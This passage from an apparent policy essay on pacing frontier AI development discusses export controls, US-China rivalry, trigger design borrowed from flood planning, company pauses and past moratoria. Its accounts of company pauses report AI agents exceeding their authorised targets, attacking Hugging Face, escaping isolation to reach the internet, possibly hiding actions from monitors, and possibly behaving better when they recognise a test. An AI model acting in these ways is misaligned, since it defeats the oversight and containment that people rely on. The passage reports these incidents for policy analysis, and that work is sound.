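| One company | Domestic and foreign rivals | Whether the company keeps its promise | Slow foreign rivals only |
| All US companies | Foreign rivals | How each company uses its compute, at home and abroad | Protect the lead while the limit lasts |
| US and Chinese companies | Secret projects and developers in other countries | How both countries use their chips | Keep track of chips and keep them from outsiders |

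Chip controls affect how long a limit on American companies alone can last. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, which expects American chips to provide about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Controls work better where governments enforce them. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

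Renting has been the largest gap in the controls, because American rules let Chinese companies use chips in foreign data centres even if they may not buy those chips. The US Commerce Department recently tightened these rules. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips, and that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months. Controls can also encourage a rival to become independent, as with DeepSeek, which is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House of Representatives committee on China, attributed Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute partly to limited capital.

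Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the case for going beyond domestic rules, which is that chip supply chains are global, harm from AI crosses borders, and competition between states may lead them to neglect safety. They propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. But advocates disagree on the threshold. In the proposals they review, regulation would start anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

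A treaty between rivals also needs a way for each side to check how the other uses its chips without exposing the other's secrets. Fist and colleagues list several possible methods, including spot checks on computations, AI systems that both sides trust to inspect confidential data, and power meters that indicate what kind of work a data centre is doing. None is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Without better tools, governments might be able to verify only a shutdown, which would make pacing "a euphemism for pausing". The alternative to these tools is large-scale inspection, which both governments might refuse.

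### Washington, Beijing and the size of the lead

Amodei supports pacing and chip controls together. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's first essay on the subject, in which he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. In his second essay, he again called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He opposes an outright pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

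Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead will seem large enough. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She blames anxiety about China's apparent strengths, many of which matter little to frontier AI. This is a difficulty for Amodei's position, because a lead makes a slowdown possible only if the country is willing to lose some of it. A government that always wants the largest possible lead will never slow down. Officials could avoid this by deciding beforehand how many months of the lead they are prepared to give up.

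The Trump administration rejected Amodei's call. Its AI plan is called "Winning the Race". Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* reports that President Trump dismissed the pacing campaign as a conspiracy. Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) sides with Trump.

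If s is 0, every month of a full stop does shorten the lead by a month. If s is 0.5, it shortens the lead by half a month. The administration's position is also less consistent than the slogan suggests, since Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in office. Defenders of such sales, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia would profit from the sales, but the argument has some force, because Washington could withhold chips from a follower that depends on them.

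Beijing was no more receptive. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", and according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China also called pacing a "Cold War tactic". In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes the risks seriously and plans a good deal of regulation, but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Combining pacing with export controls makes that premise obvious, because from Beijing's side the United States is asking for cooperation on safety while trying to keep China behind.

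China has slowed its own companies before. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that they held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Those rules mostly concerned political and social content, so they are good evidence that the state can delay releases but weaker evidence that it would do so for the reasons Amodei gives. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on publishing weights, but she expects Beijing to restrict access at home and not to share what happened.

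The two governments took a smaller step in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. They agreed to set up an AI dialogue, due to begin in November, and the White House moved to establish a hotline for reporting incidents. Neither is a commitment to slow down. A hotline needs no inspections, and each side can use it while still trying to win. But it could help with a later agreement, because the two governments would have to describe incidents in terms both accept.

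### Whether limits concentrate power

Some critics think the companies that propose limits would gain most from them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was leading the industry and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay. The rules Amodei favours would require rivals to adopt testing and audits that Anthropic already has. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably sincere but thinks it comes second to his commercial aims.

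Karpf also doubts that evaluators who work inside a company can stay independent. If they earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's backers pay them a competitive salary, they depend on those backers. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. He thinks bank supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose heavy fines.

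Amodei's second essay partly answers this by asking for legislation that would bind every frontier company, including his own. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But a law that Anthropic helps design can still serve Anthropic's interests, and it would give officials power over AI that they could misuse. Fist and colleagues accept that some authority is necessary and argue that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to direct a large shift of resources away from risky research. They want companies to publish much more about how they automate research and manage its risks, so that outsiders can judge the rules too.

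How much a limit protects incumbents depends on its form. A licence that requires expensive audits is easier for a large company than for a newcomer to obtain. A ceiling on capability mainly holds back the leader, since smaller developers can keep improving until they reach it. A ceiling is therefore a poor way for a leading company to protect its position, unless the company can keep using a stronger model internally.

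Agreements between countries raise the same issue on a larger scale. Several treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would let only one international institution develop the most capable systems. This would end the race between countries to build those systems, but leave one organisation in control of them. China already describes American efforts to ban distillation as an attempt at technological hegemony, and countries outside a US-Chinese agreement could accuse both countries of the same thing. Supporters of such agreements can reply that an unrestricted race may also leave one company or government far ahead, with no agreed limits on what it does.

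## Rules for tightening, relaxing and ending a limit

The facts behind a limit will change while it is in force. A rival may catch up, algorithms may improve faster than expected, or safety researchers may finish their work early. Whoever imposed the limit can improvise when that happens, or decide beforehand which observations will lead them to tighten, relax or end it. Flood planners have a well-developed method for deciding beforehand, because they build dikes and dams that must last for generations without knowing how far the sea will rise.

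### A flood plan with successors ready

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, treat every policy as working until a tipping point, the condition under which it stops meeting its objectives. For example, a dike might be high enough until the sea has risen by a metre. The policy's sell-by date is the year this happens, which depends on how fast the sea rises. Planners need only a rough date, such as 50 years from now, give or take ten.

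Planners first define success. They then estimate when the current policy and each alternative would stop succeeding in many possible futures, and draw the results like a metro map. Each policy is a line that ends at this tipping point, and transfer stations show where officials could switch to another policy. A route across the map is called a pathway. Finally, planners choose signposts, which are quantities to monitor, and triggers, which are the values of those quantities at which officials start a prepared action.

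Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies fresh water to large parts of the Netherlands. They defined success as a century with no floods and water shortages no more than about once in ten years. In their scenarios, the sea rises by 35 to 85 cm by 2100, and the population either falls from 16 million to 12 million or grows to 24 million. The existing policy would probably be enough for about 30 years, and improving it would add roughly another ten. After that, the country would have to store more water in the lake or use less, perhaps by growing crops that tolerate salt or drought.

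Some choices close off others. As the sea rises, the lake will no longer drain into it by gravity. Engineers could raise the lake and its dikes, which would also store more water for dry summers, or keep the lake at its present level and install large pumps. Choosing the pumps to prevent floods would limit the country's options for dealing with drought, because engineers could no longer raise the lake to store more water. Haasnoot and colleagues offer this example only as an illustration, and it leaves out much of the real delta.

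A successor also takes time to build. The dikes, dams and storm barriers that the Dutch began after the 1953 flood took about half a century to complete, according to ClimateChangePost. Officials who waited for the old defences to fail would be decades late. A record flood is a poor trigger because it would also come too late, and because extreme floods are so rare that a slow change in their frequency is hard to notice. Planners do better to watch a measure that changes steadily, such as the average sea level.

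### A pathway for a training cap

For a cap on training compute, success could mean preventing the training of dangerous models until safety researchers finish their work. The cap reaches its tipping point when a training run at the cap can produce a dangerous model. The erosion formula gives the date when this will happen, called the cap's sell-by date. That date depends mostly on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, so efficiency growth is the first signpost to monitor.

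A cap could be followed by a tighter cap, restrictions on research, or a switch to inference-only chips, and each takes a different amount of time to prepare. Officials might tighten a cap within months by changing a number in an existing law. Replacing the chips in data centres might take three years. If efficiency grows 16x a year, a cap at a thousandth of the dangerous level lasts only 2.5 years, so the government would have to order the new chips six months before the cap begins. Registering chips and training inspectors are cheap early steps that keep several of these options open. Publishing a strong model's weights makes it impossible to limit access to that model later.

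Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response to a trigger. Defensive actions protect the plan without changing it, which for an AI limit could mean hiring more inspectors. Corrective actions adjust the plan, and could include lowering the cap. Capitalising actions take advantage of good news, so officials might raise the cap once developers can monitor their models reliably. Officials reassess the whole plan if its basic assumptions have failed, and might abandon FLOP as the measure if a very small model turns out to be dangerous.

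### How early the trigger has to come

Capability keeps growing while officials respond, so they need a safety margin between the trigger and the dangerous level. If R is the time they need to respond and D is the time in which capability doubles, then

trigger = dangerous level / 2^(R/D).

Capability here means the length of task a model can complete. The table shows how far below the dangerous level the trigger has to be set.

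| Time needed to tighten the limit | Doubling every 196 days | Every four months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 times below | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Six months | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| One year | 3.6 | 8 | 17 |
| Two years | 13 | 64 | 290 |

Suppose officials consider a model dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, or four weeks of work, and tightening the limit takes a year. They would then have to set the trigger for tightening at 44 hours on the slowest trend, 20 hours on the middle one and 9 hours on the fastest. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by the spring of 2026, so officials would have missed the trigger on the fastest trend and had at most six weeks left on the middle one. If they had set the trigger at 44 hours, nobody would have known when a model reached it, because METR's tests could not reliably measure time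 horizons above 16 hours.

If officials choose the wrong trend, the tighter limit will come too late or too early. If they plan for a doubling time of 196 days and the real one is 89, a model reaches the dangerous level 166 days after the trigger, and the limit takes effect more than six months too late. If they plan for 89 days and the real one is 196, the limit takes effect about 14 months before it is needed, and society gives up the benefits it would have had in that time.

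In practice, responses also start late. If inspectors test models every three months, a model can pass the trigger just after a test, which extends a one-year response to as much as 15 months. With a four-month doubling time, officials then have to widen the margin from 8-fold to 13-fold. If the test might understate a model's ability by half, they have to double that margin.

Task length is also an imperfect stand-in for danger. A model may become dangerous because it gains access to the internet, because thousands of copies run together, or because it becomes better at hiding what it does. Officials could watch several signposts and act when any one reaches its trigger, but this produces more false alarms than watching one. Five independent signposts that each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year have a 41% chance of producing at least one between them. If officials wait until all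 five reach their triggers, they will have fewer false alarms but may miss the danger.

Using two triggers can reduce the harm from a false alarm. The first starts preparations, such as drafting orders and checking chips, and restricts nobody. The second imposes the limit. Suppose preparations take 11 months, imposing the limit takes one, and the quantity the triggers measure doubles every four months. The first trigger then has to be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level, but the second can be set at about five-sixths of it, and every model between the two stays legal. This is a strong practical argument for the kind of preparation that the Institute for Progress recommends.

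A company can respond very quickly if it has prepared. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects suspicious model behaviour. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it watches. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This procedure can stop one training run within an hour, but a government that wanted to stop runs at every company would need the authority and connections to do so in advance.

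### What happens if nobody acts

Legislatures and treaty conferences often fail to decide, so what happens if they don't act matters a great deal. This default also puts the burden of proof on those who want a different outcome, because anyone content with the default can wait.

| Rule | If nobody acts | Who has to make the case | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The limit ends | People who want to extend it | It ends before the safety work does |
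| Safety milestone | The limit stays | Developers who want to proceed | It never ends, or developers declare success too easily |
| Scheduled lowering of a cap | The cap gets tighter | People who want to keep the cap where it is | It falls faster or slower than efficiency grows |
| Start tight, then relax | The limit stays tight | People who want stronger models | Society gives up benefits for longer than necessary |
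| Start loose, then tighten | The limit stays loose | People who think the models are dangerous | The tighter limit comes too late |

An expiry date gives companies certainty and prevents officials from quietly letting a limit become permanent. But the date is a guess about how long the safety work will take. Suppose researchers have a 40% chance of finishing in any given year. A three-year limit then has a 22% chance of ending before the work is done. A limit that ends only when researchers reach that milestone would last 2.5 years on average, with an 8% chance of lasting more than five. If the milestone is impossible to reach, the limit never ends. A government could combine the two approaches by keeping the limit until researchers reach the milestone, but requiring a public vote after three years on whether the milestone is still the right one.

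A milestone is useful only if there is a sound test for whether it has been met. OpenAI would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with the monitoring milestone for its proposed perplexity limit. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI added that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It admits that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because unexpected abilities emerge at each new level of capability. If the standard is vague and developers judge their own cases, the burden of proof may be easy to meet.

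Numerical milestones are clearer but not always more reliable. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A regulator could easily turn this into a milestone, such as a rate below 1%. But Astra can often recognise a test, so its perfect score might partly reflect better behaviour under observation.

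A scheduled reduction avoids the need for a new decision every year, which is useful if the legislature is slow, but the schedule still depends on a forecast. Suppose a law divides the cap by three each year on the assumption that efficiency grows 3x a year. If efficiency grows 10x a year instead, the effective compute of a run at the cap rises 37-fold over three years. If efficiency grows only 1.5x a year, that effective compute falls by a factor of eight, and the law prohibits models that were legal and harmless when it took effect. Legislators could instead tie the schedule to measured efficiency growth, but the published measurements disagree too much for the adjustment to be automatic.

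Whether to start with a tight or a loose limit depends on which mistake is easier to correct. Officials can relax a cap in a day, but tightening it does not remove models that developers have already trained or weights they have published. This favours a tight start when harm is hard to reverse. MIRI, which favours a tight start, notes that the right level also depends on the goal. If the goal is to prevent superintelligence, the parties could raise the cap as soon as they knew that a higher level was safe. If the goal is to prevent job losses, they might not want any model to exceed the present frontier.

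If the cap starts tight, people who want to relax it may be unable to prove their case, because they cannot show that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is safe if nobody is allowed to train one. MIRI's draft partly avoids this problem because researchers could study the larger models that already exist, but those models use today's methods. A loose start provides more evidence about stronger models because developers build them. But critics then have to prove the danger early enough for officials to respond, and the companies that want to continue hold the best evidence. A loose start is therefore reasonable only if outsiders have access to that evidence and officials can tighten the limit quickly.

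### Company pauses and pledges

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a milestone rule, a promise to halt development of its models if they outpaced its safety procedures. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that the company removed the promise because the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Under the new policy, whether Anthropic pauses depends on whether it has a significant lead.

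The argument about rivals has some force, as the arithmetic of a seven-month lead showed. But Anthropic could have foreseen the problem of rivals when it made the promise. A company that can rewrite its own rule once the rule becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little assurance. Defenders can reply that a promise with honest conditions is better than an absolute one that the company would break.

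Although Anthropic had dropped the promise, it disclosed at the end of August that it had paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its old job. This is a small-scale milestone rule, although the company set the criteria and judged whether its teams had met them.

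OpenAI's pause in August also followed an accident, the attack on Hugging Face. The company stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until smaller runs had provided more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the restart to 28 August. The company mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

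OpenAI learned a lot, but not enough to prevent another accident. Within about three weeks of the restart, one of its models got onto the internet through the configuration error described earlier, and the company paused again for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them break out, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. But OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

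OpenAI resumed training after repairing the flaws and cutting off internet access, and says the pause had "a real competitive cost". It announced the repairs on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted, so outsiders could not examine them before the company relied on them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

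Anthropic planned its next delay in advance, rather than in response to an accident, by moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The extra six weeks give it time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its models' weights from theft. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models had caused "costly delays". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will extend the delay if progress falls short. The rule combines a date with a milestone, so training does not restart automatically when the date arrives. Whether the work succeeds will not be clear until 2027 at the earliest.

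Six weeks is short compared with the pace of progress. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in that time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is even more critical of Anthropic's 14-day wait before new models work on their successors. Like MIRI, he imagines a driver in fog near a cliff, and he compares the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h when the driver should stop. Amodei, who rejects a full stop, wants developers to slow down enough to navigate safely. How long a pause should last depends on how long the safety work takes, and none of these announcements gives an estimate that outsiders could check.

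Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, welcomed the summer pauses but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI has since become more predictable. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company also says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. But the reviewers, who include a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, are still inside the organisation, so Adler's demand for verification remains largely unmet.

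### Four moratoria outside AI

Governments and scientists have suspended other kinds of work because of uncertain dangers. The four cases below are famous and well documented, not a random sample. They leave out moratoria that were proposed but never adopted and those that ended unnoticed, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such limits succeed.

| Moratorium | Duration | What was supposed to end it | What ended it |
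|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | 7 months | An international conference | The conference agreed on safety rules |
| Nuclear tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, 1958–61 | 34 months | A treaty, with reviews each year | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| US funding of some gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | 38 months | A new federal policy | The government adopted a review process |
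| New genetically modified crops in the European Union, 1998–2004 | More than 5 years | Rules on labelling and tracing | The rules took effect and the Commission approved a maize |

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments judged more dangerous. They continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments.

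The seven-month moratorium produced very little evidence about the danger. Most of it came later, while research continued under the rules. In the late 1970s, for example, American government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found the result far less infectious than the virus. The government began relaxing its guidelines in 1979. The moratorium delayed some experiments by months, and the strict early guidelines delayed some by years, but bacteria were producing human insulin in a laboratory by 1978. This is the best historical case for starting with tight limits and then relaxing them. However, conditions were unusually favourable, because few laboratories could do the work and most of them depended on public grants that the government could withhold.

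The gain-of-function pause covered research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It initially stopped 21 projects, but the government later exempted ten of them. A commissioned study of more than 1,000 pages compared the risks and benefits, but records of laboratory accidents were too poor to estimate the absolute risk reliably. The pause ended in December 2017 because officials had agreed on a procedure for reviewing future projects, although no one had measured the danger. The dispute continued, and President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025.

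European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998, without passing a formal ban. In June 1999, several declared that they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. During the pause, large British field trials found fewer weeds and fewer insects of some kinds in fields of herbicide-resistant beet and spring oilseed rape than in conventional fields, but more in fields of resistant maize. The difference came from how farmers used the herbicides. This evidence did not settle the conflict, which was also about trust in companies and regulators.

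European governments could maintain the moratorium on genetically modified crops just by not voting for approvals. American maize exporters put their losses at about $300 million a year, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had caused undue delays. The end of the moratorium did not oblige anyone to plant the crops, and farmers in the European Union still grow very few of them. The moratorium suggests that a regulator who can block an AI model by doing nothing needs a deadline for giving reasons.

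The nuclear moratorium was the only one of the four that a participant broke. The three powers stopped testing late in 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. France, which was not a party, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing with little warning and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States tested underground two weeks later but took until the following April to begin atmospheric tests. American officials concluded that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret during the talks.

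The negotiators had hoped to learn how to detect violations, but American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell apart from earthquakes than experts had thought. The United States then paid for a large research programme in seismology, which continued long after the moratorium. The treaty of 1963 still allowed tests underground, but banned them in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection was easier and the parties could therefore verify a ban. The burst of Soviet tests also shows that inspectors of an AI moratorium would have to look for preparations, such as unused chips and untested methods, as well as forbidden training runs.

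In the three cases that ended by agreement, the people in charge had settled on rules for managing the danger while its size was still in dispute. A law that kept an AI limit in place until researchers proved stronger models safe would require more than any of these moratoria achieved. A more realistic condition for lifting the limit would be a working system of tests, monitoring and outside inspection, and the power to reimpose the limit if inspectors found a new danger.
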